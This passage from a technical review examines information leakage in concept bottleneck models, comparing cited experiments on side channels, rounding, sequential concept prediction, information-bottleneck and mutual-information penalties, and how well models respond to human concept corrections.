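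But the models don't receive the true concept values. The hard bottleneck predicts the 22 concepts itself and classifies only 47.9% of the birds correctly, 37 percentage points below the classifier given the true concepts. The remaining uncertainty about a label, in bits, is at least twice the error rate of the best possible guess. If the hard bottleneck's label predictor is close to the best possible, its concept predictions leave at least 2 × 0.521 ≈ 1.04 bits of uncertainty about the label, more than the true concepts do.

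A side channel in the bird model can therefore separate species that share a set of labels and make up for mistakes in detecting concepts. Such mistakes do more harm when the list is shorter, because a long list has many overlapping concepts and the label predictor can often identify a species despite a few errors. This would explain why shortening the list lowered the hard bottleneck's accuracy by 22 points but lowered that of the classifier on true concepts by only 15. Since the residual model's 68.2% is still below 84.9%, we can't tell from its accuracy alone how much of the gain came from separating species and how much from making up for mistakes.

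A much larger side channel gave a similar improvement. Espinosa Zarlenga trained a hybrid model with 500 unlabelled units beside 22 bird concepts, again with extra training on true concept values. It reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained model with the same concepts and no side channel. Better concept detection cannot explain the difference, because the average concept AUC was 93.7% in the hybrid and 93.9% in the other model. The hybrid also still responded to corrections.

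The hybrid was five points more accurate than the residual model, which has only 20 unlabelled units, but the extra units may not be the reason, because the two experiments also differed in image size and training method. In Marcou and colleagues' results, the extra training on true concepts raised accuracy on the short bird list from 64.4% to 68.2% while the number of unlabelled units stayed at 20.

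Marcou and colleagues' unconstrained network shows that width can affect accuracy even when capacity is ample. The network doesn't use concept labels, yet its accuracy on birds fell from 68.6% to 64.8% when the concept list was shortened. This is probably because they matched the width of its last hidden layer to the residual model, which reduced it from 132 units to 42. In principle, 42 continuous units can easily hold the 7.64 bits that identify a species, but the narrower network learned a less accurate solution.

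### Experiments that vary the width

With the full list of 112 bird concepts, Sawada and Nakamura measured an error of 19.9% for an ordinary bottleneck, 18.3% with 16 unlabelled units and 17.7% with 144. Going from 16 to 144 units lowered the error by only 0.6 points, which is within the variation between training runs. The true concepts already determine the species here, so the small gains probably come from compensating for errors in detecting the concepts or from a more flexible label predictor.

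The number of unlabelled units also understates the size of this model's side channel. Its label predictor multiplies each unit by a weight that another network computes for each photograph. Those weights can carry information about the species too, and Debot and Marra count them as part of the side channel.

In *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*, Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023) tested a wider range, from no unlabelled units to 64, doubling the number at each step. One task had the same set-up as the worked example, CIFAR-100 with the 20 superclasses as concepts. They measured accuracy under three conditions: in normal use, with the true superclass supplied, and with the superclass prediction taken from another image at random.

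| Side channel | Normal use | True superclass | Superclass from another image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 20% | 1% |
| Ordinary | 60% | 72% | 59% |
| Trained to share little information with the concepts | 60% | 83% | 8% |

Given the true superclass, the model without a side channel reached the 20% ceiling. Its accuracy in normal use was 11%, which suggests that it predicted the right superclass for only about 55% of the images. A side channel that only chose among the five classes in the predicted superclass could not raise accuracy much above 55%, so an accuracy of 60% is weak evidence that the side channel did more.

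The last column confirms this. The model with an ordinary side channel lost only one point when its superclass prediction came from another image. By Fano's inequality, a side channel that alone gives 59% accuracy on 100 classes must hold at least 2.9 bits about the class. At most 2.32 of those bits can distinguish classes within a superclass, so at least 0.6 bits repeated information about the superclass.

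The model in the last row was as accurate as the ordinary model in normal use, but its side channel overlapped much less with the concepts. When given the true superclass, it reached 83% accuracy, which requires at least 1.3 bits beyond the concepts, while the ordinary model reached 72%, which requires at least 0.9 bits. These results show that two models can be equally accurate in normal use and differ greatly in what their side channels hold. The bit counts are minimums, so they do not prove that one side channel held more of the missing information than the other.

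Zabounidis and colleagues plotted accuracy against the width of the side channel for the tests with true or random concepts. When given the true superclass, the ordinary model was most accurate with about two unlabelled units and became less accurate as more were added. Two units with continuous values can easily hold the missing 2.32 bits, so the extra units probably made it easier for the model to duplicate the superclass and ignore the concept scores. When training discouraged this duplication, accuracy kept rising as the side channel grew.

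When the bird photographs had the concept values that annotators marked for each photograph, accuracy instead rose steadily with the width of the side channel for every method. Without a side channel, the model reached 37% accuracy using the true values of all 112 concepts, almost the same as the 37.5% that Saralajew and colleagues found with such labels. If that is close to the best possible accuracy, the concepts lack at least 1.26 bits of the information needed to identify the species. The same 112 concepts lack none of it when each species has a single set of values. How much information must bypass the concepts therefore depends on how people label the examples as well as on which concepts they choose.

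None of these experiments limits the side channel to a known number of bits and measures how accuracy rises with that limit. Marcou and colleagues come closest because their unlabelled variables are binary. They compared models with 20 and 500 of these variables, and with the extra training on true concepts, the two behaved similarly as users corrected more concepts. But 20 bits is already far more than the 7.64 needed to identify a bird species, and the 20-bit limit applies only to a single random draw of the variables. The training objective averages the label predictor's output over 100 draws, so the result can also depend on each variable's probability, which is continuous.

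For language models, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports results only with the full residual and with none. Removing the residual lowered the score on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning, from about 0.36 to 0.31. Researchers could run a more precise test on CIFAR-100 by restricting the side channel to one, two, four or five fixed values, supplying the true superclass, and comparing the results with the ceilings of 20%, 40%, 80% and 100%. Any shortfall would come from what the model failed to learn or use, since the capacity and the information needed are both known.

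## Methods that block leakage or separate the side channel, and what they cost

Rounding is the simplest defence against leakage. Once every score is 0 or 1, the label predictor can no longer use the difference between 0.02 and 0.08. But rounding can greatly reduce accuracy when the concept list is short. Marcou and colleagues trained a hard bottleneck with nine concepts for the animal photographs, and it was 24 points less accurate than concept embeddings, which can carry extra information.

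Rounding limits each score to one bit, but it does not ensure that the bit is about the concept. Suppose the concept predictor is still trained on errors in the answer and learns to mark "stripes" as present for frogs. Each of the four animals then has a different pair of rounded values for "stripes" and "fur", and the model is 100% accurate even though the concept list allows only 75%. Rounding is therefore safest when the concept predictor learns only from concept labels and the label predictor learns only from true concept values.

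Rounding also discards uncertainty, since scores of 0.51 and 0.99 both become "present". Lockhart and colleagues tried to keep the uncertainty without the leakage with Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random neurons at test time, runs the concept predictor many times on the same input, and averages the results. They compared averaging the soft scores with rounding each score before averaging.

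| Dataset | Soft score | Average of soft scores | Average of rounded scores | Rounded score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four clusters, concept irrelevant to the answer | 85.6% | 83.7% | 49.7% | 49.5% |
| Concept absent from every example | 98.1% | 97.9% | 48.7% | 47.4% |
| Odd or even digits, with both named digits removed | 67.3% | 64.9% | 50.2% | 50.5% |
| Concept impossible to determine for one answer | 99.7% | 99.3% | 95.2% | 51.9% |
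| Concept slightly ambiguous for one answer | 99.5% | 99.8% | 59.5% | 48.6% |

Averaging soft scores lets the information back in because, in every run, an input's score depends on its distance from the boundary between "present" and "absent". Averaging cancels the variation between runs but preserves the information about distance. Rounding each run's score first gives an input far from the boundary the same vote every time, so its average is exactly 0 or 1. Only inputs near the boundary get split votes.

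This protection depends on the runs agreeing. If 2% of runs predict "fur" for snakes and 8% predict it for frogs, the averages are again 0.02 and 0.08. Averaging rounded scores also recovered only 11 of the 51 points that separate rounded from soft scores (last row of the table). Some of the other 40 points may have come from leakage, so the experiment doesn't show how much legitimate uncertainty was lost.

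### Hard concepts predicted one after another

Havasi and colleagues instead keep the uncertainty by drawing many sets of yes-or-no concepts from the predicted probabilities, running the label predictor on each set, and averaging the results. The label predictor learned from true concept values, so for "no stripes, no fur" it gives snakes and frogs equal probability. Raising the predicted probability of "fur" from 0.02 to 0.08 makes the model draw "fur" more often, but no draw favours snakes over frogs.

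They attributed the low accuracy of hard models to incomplete concept lists and to concept predictors that usually treat concepts as independent once the image is known. Suppose a blurred photograph shows an animal with either fur or scales, with equal probability. An independent predictor gives each concept a probability of 0.5, so a quarter of its draws have both fur and scales and another quarter have neither. The label predictor never learned to handle either combination.

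Their autoregressive predictor avoids this by predicting the concepts in sequence:

p(c₁, …, c_K | x) = p(c₁|x) × p(c₂|x,c₁) × … × p(c_K|x,c₁,…,c_{K−1}).

If the first draw is "fur", the second step can give "scales" a probability close to zero. A user may correct a concept that comes late in the sequence, after the earlier ones have been drawn. The model then weights each draw by the probability it gave to the corrected value. Suppose half the draws have fur, and "scales" has a probability of 0.02 after "fur" and 0.98 after "no fur". When a user sets "scales" to present, these probabilities become the weights, and the probability of fur falls from 50% to 2%.

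Havasi and colleagues tested the predictor on complete concept lists, where the only addition to the hard model was predicting the concepts in order. The concept columns show how often a model got every concept right at once.

| Model | Hospital records: all concepts | Hospital records: answer | Birds: all concepts | Birds: species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, sequential training | 38.7% | 47.6% | 46.1% | 73.9% |
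| Soft, joint training (λ = 0.1) | 35.6% | 48.0% | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Hard, concepts independent | 38.7% | 46.6% | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, concepts in sequence | 41.0% | 48.5% | 81.4% | 81.7% |

Predicting concepts in sequence raised the hard model's accuracy by about two points on both tasks, enough to match or nearly match joint training. The comparison with soft models is not entirely fair on the bird task, because the hard models had a two-layer label predictor and the soft ones had a linear one.

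Another, less favourable explanation for the bird result is that the sequential predictor may recognise the species from the image and the first few concepts, then fill in the rest of that species' labels, which rounding doesn't prevent. Every bird of a species has the same concept labels, so getting all 112 right is almost the same as naming the species, and the predictor's accuracies on these two tasks are nearly identical.

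Modelling the relationships between concepts cannot supply information that the concept list lacks. The stochastic bottleneck, which samples related concepts jointly instead of in sequence, was only about one point more accurate than the plain hard model on Marcou and colleagues' short bird list. To supply the missing information, Havasi and colleagues added the side channel described earlier, which recovered the accuracy of jointly trained soft models on shortened lists. It had 20 units for the hospital records and 100 for the birds, and more units gave no significant improvement. The hard scores still block leakage, but the side channel gives the model a second path to its prediction, which can duplicate information in the concepts.

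Both additions increase training time. On the hospital records, the reported times work out to about 9 minutes for the hard model, 58 minutes with concepts predicted in sequence, and 2.6 hours with the side channel as well. For birds, where the image network accounts for more of the computation, the times are 2.1, 4.6 and 4.9 hours.

### Training with an information bottleneck

A developer who wants to keep soft scores can penalise the extra information during training. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* proposes the "minimal" concept bottleneck model, in which each unit should hold information about its own concept and nothing else. If Zⱼ is the content of unit *j* and Cⱼ is its concept's true value, the quantity to reduce is

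I(Zⱼ;X|Cⱼ),

the information that the unit holds about the image beyond the concept. The model cannot calculate this directly, so training uses an upper bound. The bound is the average divergence between the distribution of the unit's value for a particular image and a distribution that depends only on the concept's true value. If both are bell curves with the same spread σ, the divergence is

(μ(x) − m(cⱼ))² / 2σ²,

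where μ(x) is the unit's average value for the image and m(cⱼ) is the target for "present" or "absent". Snakes and frogs both lack fur, so they share a target, and the penalty pulls their "fur" values together.

The random spread matters as much as the pull. Because the spread is fixed, a larger weight in the label predictor magnifies the noise along with the gap between scores. Without the spread, the predictor could compensate for a smaller gap with a larger weight, as in the earlier example with scores of 0.99 and 0.97.

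If the penalty reaches zero and the noise in different units is independent, the scores contain no information beyond the true concept values. This prevents leakage, but it also limits accuracy to what those values allow. For the four animals, accuracy falls from 100% to 75%, which is the full loss from predicting with only the listed concepts.

Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, use a different penalty. With Z as the network's internal representation and C as the concept layer, their training maximises

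I(Z;C) + I(C;Y) − β I(X;C).

The first two terms reward concepts that the representation supports and that predict the answer. The third penalises all information about the image in the concept layer. One version replaces these terms with cross-entropies and an estimate of the concepts' entropy, and the other estimates I(X;C) directly.

This penalty does not distinguish a concept's proper content from leakage. For example, the "fur" score of 0.95 for tigers and bears, 0.02 for snakes and 0.08 for frogs holds 1.5 bits about the image. One bit is whether the animal has fur, and the other 0.5 bits separate snakes from frogs. Removing the leak would reduce the penalty by 0.5β but also reduce the information about the answer by 0.5 bits. For any β below 1, keeping the leak therefore improves the objective, apart from its small effect on the concept error. Galliamov and colleagues used β = 0.5.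 Their penalty should work better against information irrelevant to the answer, such as the background colour.

They added it to seven kinds of model. The table gives results for four of them on the full list of bird concepts, using the version that estimates I(X;C). A lower Oracle Impurity Score means each concept's score holds less information about other concepts.

| Model | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with penalty | Impurity without penalty | Impurity with penalty |
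|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, independent training | 64.4% | 69.1% | 3.77 | 3.69 |
| Soft, joint training | 70.8% | 72.6% | 4.69 | 2.00 |
| Concepts in sequence | 76.1% | 77.4% | 3.90 | 2.72 |
| Concept embeddings trained for corrections | 75.9% | 77.3% | 8.74 | 6.07 |

The penalty apparently caused little or no loss of accuracy here. On the animal photographs, the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 1.3 points to a gain of 0.3 across all models and both versions. On aPY, a third set of photographs, the penalty raised the soft joint model's accuracy from 79.7% to 86.0%, close to the 86.6% of an unconstrained network. For birds, the unconstrained network was still far more accurate, at 91.9%.

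Several results make it doubtful that compression explains these gains. The hard model gained the most accuracy on birds, but its impurity barely changed. Plain bottlenecks held more information about the image with the penalty than without it, which is the opposite of what the penalty should do. Galliamov and colleagues suggest that the models without the penalty compress too indiscriminately and lose useful features. But the method also requires a probabilistic encoder, which changes how the penalised models compute their concepts and may account for some of the improvement. A test of six values of β was inconclusive.

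The evidence for reduced leakage is also mixed. Galliamov and colleagues report a reduction in every setting, but the hard independent model's impurity rose slightly, from 12.3 to 12.6, when they randomly removed half the concepts. Parisini and colleagues' comparisons also showed that the Oracle Impurity Score is a weak measure. Accuracy after concept corrections is a more direct indication of leakage. The penalty raised the soft joint model's average bird accuracy over successive stages of correction from 54.4% to 64.6%, a clear improvement but still below the 72.6% that the model reached without any corrections. This average also conflicts with the plotted results, which Galliamov and colleagues describe as rising with every correction.

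### Separating the side channel from the concepts

A side channel tends to copy the concepts because copying is easier than encoding only what they leave out. In the CIFAR-100 example, a side channel that encoded only the missing information would use the same value for "lion" and "rose". But the image features that distinguish a lion from a bear also distinguish it from a rose, so a network that learns to recognise lions also learns the superclass. It would need extra training pressure to discard the superclass information.

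Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangled Concept-Residual Models*, call this duplication "concept-residual overlap" and reduce it by penalising the mutual information between the concepts and the side channel. In 2023, Zabounidis and colleagues compared this penalty with two simpler methods. One penalises the covariance between each concept and each side-channel unit, and the other whitens all the units together. Both remove only correlations, so, like concept whitening, they can leave non-linear dependence, which mutual information also measures.

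In the 2023 experiments, the label predictor received true concept values during training, and label errors were used to update the side channel but not the concept predictor. This "semi-independent" training prevents label errors from adding information to the concept scores, so any remaining problem should come from the side channel.

To estimate mutual information, the method trains a small network, q(r|c), that predicts the side channel's content *r* from the concepts *c*. It then calculates

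[average of log q(r|c) over matching pairs] − [average of log q(r|c) over mismatched pairs].

A matching pair comes from one image, while a mismatched pair combines the concepts of one image with the side channel of another. If the side channel contains no information about the concepts, matching pairs are no easier to predict than mismatched ones, and the difference is zero. Training alternates between improving *q* and adjusting the main model to reduce the difference.

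The estimate is an upper bound when *q* is accurate, but it can be loose. Suppose half the animals have fur and a yes-or-no unit agrees with "fur" 90% of the time. The average of log₂ *q* is −0.47 for matching pairs and −1.74 for mismatched ones, so the estimate is 1.27 bits. The true mutual information is 0.53 bits, and a yes-or-no unit can hold at most 1 bit. The estimate therefore works better as a penalty than as a measurement.

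On CIFAR-100, as the earlier results showed, this penalty left normal accuracy at 60% and greatly increased the model's dependence on its concepts. The covariance penalty and whitening had no such effect. With a superclass prediction from another image, both models still reached 59%. The results for bird species and knee grades, where the concept lists are complete, were less one-sided:

| Side channel | Birds: normal use | Birds: concepts from another image | Knees: normal use | Knees: concepts from another image |
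|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 2% | 69% | 39% |
| Ordinary | 79% | 75% | 72% | 67% |
| Covariance penalty | 79% | 61% | 72% | 56% |
| Whitening | 79% | 60% | 71% | 38% |
| Mutual information penalty | 76% | 19% | 67% | 40% |

With the ordinary side channel, the bird concepts had little effect on predictions, since replacing them with another bird's lowered accuracy by only four points. The mutual information penalty restored most of their effect, but it also lowered normal accuracy by three points on birds and five on knees. This removed most of the accuracy gained from the side channel on birds and left accuracy on knees lower than with no side channel.

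Separation lowers accuracy here but not on CIFAR-100 because the concept lists here are complete, meaning the true concepts already determine the bird species. The ordinary side channel therefore probably helped by repeating concepts that the concept predictor had got wrong, and a penalty on repetition removes that help. In CIFAR-100, the side channel can distinguish the classes within a superclass without repeating the superclass.

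Separation can also lower accuracy when the concept labels are unreliable. With the bird concepts that annotators had marked for each photograph, the mutual information penalty lowered normal accuracy from 76% to 73%. Supplying the annotators' values raised it only to 75%, while the model with the ordinary side channel reached 77% with those values. Zabounidis and colleagues conclude that the penalty did harm here because it made the model use incorrect concepts.

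The 2026 paper covers CIFAR-100 and the bird and knee datasets, and adds CelebA and the animal photographs. It reports substantial overlap in standard models. Reducing the overlap with the mutual information penalty made the models rely more on their concepts and respond better to corrections, "without sacrificing predictive performance". This result is more favourable than the 2023 figures for birds and knees, so the loss in performance probably depends on how the model is trained as well as on the concept list.

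Complete independence may not be the right goal. Marcou and colleagues argue that unlabelled variables should be neither independent of the concepts nor redundant with them, because their model uses the dependence to update those variables after a concept is corrected. This update requires dependence in the model's uncertainty about a single image. If "fur" and an unlabelled variable merely tend to occur in the same images, correcting "fur" may not change the other variable. A penalty on mutual information does not distinguish these two kinds of dependence.

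### Switching the side channel off at random

Side-channel dropout leaves the contents of the side channel unrestricted but makes it unreliable during training. For a randomly chosen share *p* of the training steps, the model replaces the whole side channel with zeros. On average it then minimises

(1 − *p*) × error with the side channel + *p* × error without it.

Suppose one concept and one side-channel unit both predict the answer perfectly and have the same scale. Without dropout, their weights in a linear label predictor grow at the same rate at the start of training. If the side channel is dropped with probability *p* = 0.8, its weight is updated in only a fifth of the steps, so the concept's weight grows five times as fast. Dropout therefore makes the side channel less likely to duplicate the concepts.

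Randomly switching off the side channel has less effect on information that the concepts lack. For example, the unit that is 1 only for snakes may also be 0 when it is switched off. For an animal without stripes or fur, 0 then means either a frog or a missing signal, so the best probability for "frog" is 1/(1 + *p*), or 56% when *p* is 0.8. The model is less confident, but it still names every frog and snake correctly when the side channel is on, and its Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) remains 75%.

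This fits the bird results of Kalampalikis and colleagues, in which models kept nearly the same accuracy with far fewer concepts, and frequent dropout kept the concepts' importance high. However, a label predictor flexible enough to detect when the side channel is off can learn two strategies, using the concepts when the side channel is off and the side channel when it is on. Raising *p* then might not change how the model behaves in normal use. This may be why, in the CelebA tests, dropout raised the SIS less than a direct penalty on side-channel use did.

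### Separation and reliance

Debot and Marra object that separating the two paths does not by itself reduce reliance on the side channel, and the CIFAR-100 example supports them. Suppose the concepts always give the right superclass and an independent five-valued message always picks the right class within it. The two paths share no information, but fixing the message at one value changes 80% of the answers, so the SIS is only 20%.

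But separation does rule out the extreme case in which the side channel supplies the whole answer and the concepts are superfluous. If a side channel *z* is independent of the true concepts C, then

I(Y;*z*) ≤ I(Y;*z*|C) ≤ H(Y|C).

By itself, the side channel can therefore hold no more information about the answer than the concepts leave undetermined. In the example that is 2.32 of 6.64 bits, and with a complete concept list it is zero. Real penalties achieve only partial independence, so a side channel can exceed this limit in practice. The bird model with the mutual information penalty had a complete concept list, but it still lost 32 points when its side channel came from another image.

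Debot and Marra also object that separation can hurt models that need the side channel to combine concepts. In their earlier example, where the answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present, two extra units let a linear label predictor get every case right. If the four combinations are equally common, those units hold 1.5 bits, all determined by the concepts. A mutual information penalty counts all 1.5 bits as duplication. If it removes them all, accuracy falls from 100% to 75%, even though the side channel carried nothing from outside the vocabulary. A non-linear label predictor can avoid this loss by combining the concepts itself, but users can no longer read each concept's effect from a single weight.

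## Whether leakage harms correction and explanation

Many of these methods lower accuracy when the concept list is incomplete, so whether they are worth using depends on how much harm leakage does. Critics argue that leakage makes corrections unreliable and explanations misleading, and that the hidden cues may fail on unfamiliar inputs.

Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade (how aggressive the tumour looks under a microscope). The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts describes. In training, the model may learn to encode signs of spread in its concept scores. A doctor who sees only "high grade" then doesn't know the real basis for the recommendation. Correcting the grade may also change the hidden information about spread, so the recommendation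 may change for reasons unrelated to the grade.

### Corrections that erase information or have little effect

The effect of a correction depends on where the model stores the extra information. Suppose the "fur" score is 0.02 for snakes and 0.08 for frogs, and a user sets both to the true value of 0. This erases the only difference between the two animals' scores. A model that was 100% accurate with its own scores can be at most 75% accurate once all its concepts have their true values.

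Parisini and colleagues found such losses in models that scored equally well on ordinary tests. On a numerical task, two models each got about 99% of both concepts and answers right. With every concept corrected, one was as accurate as a label predictor trained on true concept values, while the other was 30 points less accurate. The second model used unbounded concept scores rather than scores between 0 and 1, which leaves more room for extra information. On images of flat shapes, two models with the same 96.5% accuracy differed by 14 points after full correction. The less accurate one was trained with a tenth as much weight on concept errors.

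Debot and Marra point out that a model's response to corrections depends on its architecture and on whether the corrected scores resemble those in training, as well as on leakage. A poor response is therefore not proof of leakage, although some studies treat it as such. For example, an unbounded score has no natural value for "present", so someone has to choose one, and a poor choice could lower accuracy without any leakage.

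Correcting a concept doesn't remove the information in a side channel, but the correction may have little effect because the label predictor may not need the corrected score. Espinosa Zarlenga tested a hybrid bird classifier with 22 concepts and 500 unlabelled units. After ordinary joint training, its accuracy didn't rise as users corrected its concepts.

A model can respond well to corrections and still have leakage. Parisini and colleagues found concept embedding models that lost no accuracy under full correction despite severe leakage. In these models, each concept has a "present" vector and an "absent" vector, and a correction selects one of them. Suppose the model gives "fur" a probability of 0.5 for a snake, so the label predictor receives an equal mixture of both vectors. When a user sets "fur" to absent, the label predictor receives only the "absent" vector. If that vector also encodes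 "snake", the prediction improves, even though the absence of fur doesn't distinguish snakes from frogs.

Concept embedding models usually train with random corrections, which reward the network for putting more information about the answer into whichever vector matches the concept's true value. Parisini and colleagues call this imbalance "alignment leakage". They found it on bird photographs and one numerical dataset, but not on three other image datasets. They suggest it may partly explain why these models respond so well to corrections.

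### Side channels on unfamiliar images

A plain bottleneck has an advantage over a model with a side channel when a photograph is unlike those in training. Each correction replaces a score with a fixed value, so once a user has corrected every concept, the label predictor receives the same input for a noisy photograph as for a clean one. A side channel still depends on the photograph and may produce values that the label predictor did not receive in training. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) named this effect "leakage poisoning" in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*.

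The test used bird photographs and the full list of 112 concepts. In the noisy versions, up to 10% of the pixels' colour values were set to the minimum or maximum. The table compares a plain bottleneck with the post-hoc model of Yuksekgonul and colleagues, with and without its side channel.

| Model | Clean, no corrections | Clean, all concepts corrected | Noisy, no corrections | Noisy, all concepts corrected |
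|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain bottleneck | 71.0% | 98.0% | 14.4% | 98.0% |
| Post-hoc, no side channel | 69.0% | 83.5% | 3.8% | 83.8% |
| Post-hoc, with side channel | 71.8% | 88.1% | 4.3% | 50.3% |

After full correction, a clean and a noisy photograph of the same bird differ only in the side channel, so the side channel causes the whole drop in accuracy from 88.1% to 50.3%. On noisy photographs, the version without a side channel was 33 points more accurate, far more than the variation of 7 to 10 points between training runs. The concept list was complete, so in principle the model did not need the side channel.

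Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose a minimum standard for such cases. After a user corrects any set of concepts, the model should be at least as accurate as an ideal predictor that receives only those concepts' values. Their model, designed to meet this standard, represents each concept with a fixed vector plus an adjustment computed from the photograph. It multiplies the adjustment by 1 − H(*p*), where H(*p*) is the entropy in bits of the predicted concept probability. At *p* = 0.99 it keeps 92% of the adjustment, and at *p* = 0.5 it keeps none. Concept predictions tend to be less certain on unfamiliar images, so this side channel usually weakens where it is least reliable.

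This model was up to about 20 points more accurate after full correction than ordinary concept embeddings on photographs shrunk to a quarter of their size. With incomplete lists of animal and face concepts, it outperformed an estimate of the ideal concepts-only predictor on noisy images, so some useful extra information survived the noise. But the mechanism relies on the model being uncertain, so a confident mistake would leave the adjustment almost fully on. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues note that an expert cannot correct a concept that the noise has made unrecognisable.

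The TravelingBirds dataset provides another test by changing the backgrounds. Each species has its own kind of background in training and a different one in testing. Yellow-headed blackbirds, for example, appear in front of aircraft carriers in training and in saunas in testing. A side channel can carry the background to the label predictor, and correcting the bird's features does not remove that information. With a shortened concept list and every concept corrected, the new model was more than 10 points more accurate on the changed backgrounds than a concept embedding model trained specifically for corrections. But with the full list and no corrections, a hybrid with unlabelled units did better than the new model, so a side channel doesn't always make a model more vulnerable to misleading backgrounds.

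### The argument for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga, who led that work, later argued in the position paper *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that researchers should control leakage rather than try to eliminate it. In slides for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Espinosa Zarlenga doubts only the claims about corrections and interpretability, not those about safety. The position paper accepts that leakage can make corrections less effective on unfamiliar inputs and can help a model learn misleading cues, but argues that such cues are a problem for neural networks in general. That is true of the backgrounds, but it does not explain the result of the noise experiment, in which fully corrected models without a side channel lost no accuracy.

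The main argument starts from the premise that most concept lists are incomplete, which reduces accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga assumes, citing user studies, that a large loss of accuracy is unacceptable even if it makes the model more interpretable. If so, some information has to bypass the named concepts, and the question is whether it can do so without making corrections useless.

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage "benign" when it meets two conditions, the ones that Verghese and colleagues turned into discrepancy measures. Let C̄ᵢ be the part of concept *i*'s representation that a correction changes, Rᵢ the remaining part, and R all the remaining parts together. In a hybrid model, R is the content of the unlabelled units. The conditions are

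sufficiency: I(Y;R|C) ≈ I(Y;X|C)

localization: I(Y;C̄ᵢ|Rᵢ,Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y;Cᵢ|C₋ᵢ),

where C₋ᵢ is the true values of all the other concepts and Ĉ₋ᵢ is their representations in the model. Sufficiency means that R supplies the information the concept list lacks. Localization means that the part a user can correct contributes as much to the answer as the concept's true value should.

In the four-animal example, a model with "stripes", "fur" and a side-channel unit that is 1 only for snakes meets the sufficiency condition, because the unit supplies the missing 0.5 bits. When "fur" is known, the true value of "stripes" adds 0.5 bits by separating tigers from bears. The "stripes" score adds the same amount when the side channel is also known, so localization holds for that concept. If the side channel instead identifies each animal, the model still meets the sufficiency condition, but the "stripes"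 score adds nothing and localization fails.

These conditions describe the information available to the label predictor, and Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges that they do not guarantee a good response to corrections. The label predictor also has to use the right parts of that information. Verghese and colleagues proved that even then, correcting only some of the concepts can make the answer worse.

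### The loss with every concept corrected

To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training objective:

usual error + λ_int × error in the answer when every concept has its true value.

To compute the added term, the model processes the photograph as usual, replaces all its concept scores with the true values, keeps the side channel unchanged and predicts the answer. This requires only one more pass through the label predictor. For a concept embedding model, it increased training time by about 10%.

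Espinosa Zarlenga proves that minimising the added term maximises I(Y;R|C), as sufficiency requires. The proof assumes that a correction cleanly separates each concept from the rest of the representation, so it cannot show that training will produce localization. A side channel that directly encodes the animal label also makes the term zero, even if the label predictor ignores every concept.

For localization, Espinosa Zarlenga relies on neural networks' tendency to learn simple solutions. The added term gives the label predictor the true concept values in known positions. Using those values should be simpler than training another part of the network to infer the same information from the photograph.

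Experiments by Zabounidis and colleagues (2023) suggest that this tendency can be too weak. They trained with true concept values and a side channel, which amounts to training on the added term, yet their ordinary bird model hardly used its concepts.

A side channel can easily memorise the training answers in the SUN dataset, which has 717 types of scene and only about 20 images of each. In an experiment on SUN, Espinosa Zarlenga therefore also switched off 75% of the unlabelled units at random during training, so that the label predictor would rely on the concepts. The need for this extra step suggests that the added term works best when the side channel cannot predict the training answers by itself.

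### Results with 22 bird concepts

Espinosa Zarlenga's main tests used bird photographs with 22 of the usual 112 concepts. Despite leakage, concept embeddings trained with random corrections, a probabilistic model and a hybrid with a small side channel all became more accurate as users corrected concepts. The hybrid with 500 unlabelled units, a joint model with unbounded scores, and concept embeddings trained without random corrections did not improve. With all 112 concepts, every model improved, although some much less than others. These results show that leakage can prevent useful corrections when the concept list is incomplete, but does not always do so.

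Adding the new term made all three unresponsive models improve with corrections. The hybrid also kept its large accuracy advantage over an independently trained model, which can benefit little from leakage. After several corrections, the hybrid was more accurate than the independent model with all 22 concepts corrected, so its unlabelled units probably supplied useful information that the concepts lacked.

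The results were less favourable when the concept scores carried the extra information. On animal photographs with only nine concepts, a joint model trained with the added term and using scores between 0 and 1 was at first more accurate than the independent model. It became less accurate as users corrected its concepts, because each correction erased some of the extra information. Training with the added term can make the label predictor use true values, but it cannot preserve that information.

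Espinosa Zarlenga also applied the term to a network with no training penalty for wrong concept predictions. Twenty-two units in its last hidden layer served as concept units, and the added term replaced their values with the true ones. In normal use, the network could put any values in these units, but it still learned to respond to corrections, and the units predicted their assigned concepts with an average AUC of 80.8%, where 50% is chance. The label predictor probably learned what a high or low value in each unit meant, which rewarded the rest of the network for producing similar values.

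This network used concept labels in training, because the added term requires them, but it was not directly trained to predict them. Its AUC was well below the 93.7% of the hybrid, which was directly trained to do so. A network can therefore respond well to corrections even if its concept scores describe the photograph rather poorly.

### What the largest weights can show

Espinosa Zarlenga also tested whether the 500-unit hybrid uses concepts the same way as the independent model. Both have linear label predictors, so each species has a list of weights. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga counted how many of the five largest weights the two models shared.

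| Models compared | Average overlap, out of five |
|---|---|
| Two independent models from different training runs | 4.45 |
| Independent model and hybrid with the added term | 4.31 |
| Independent model and hybrid without the added term | 2.01 |

The difference between 4.45 and 4.31 was not statistically significant, and Espinosa Zarlenga found the same pattern with longer and shorter lists of top weights. This is good evidence that the added term made the concepts important to the hybrid. Without that term, most of the five largest weights were different, even though both hybrids had the same 22 concepts available.

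However, units with small weights can together contribute more than the concepts with the largest weights. Suppose five concepts each have a weight of 1 for some species, and 500 unlabelled units each have a weight of 0.05. If every concept and unit has a value of 1, the concepts add 5 to the species' score and the unlabelled units add 25. The unlabelled units can also take values far above 1, so even a very small weight can have a large effect. The total weight on each group, which Debot and Marra reported for their own linear model, would be a better but still rough guide.

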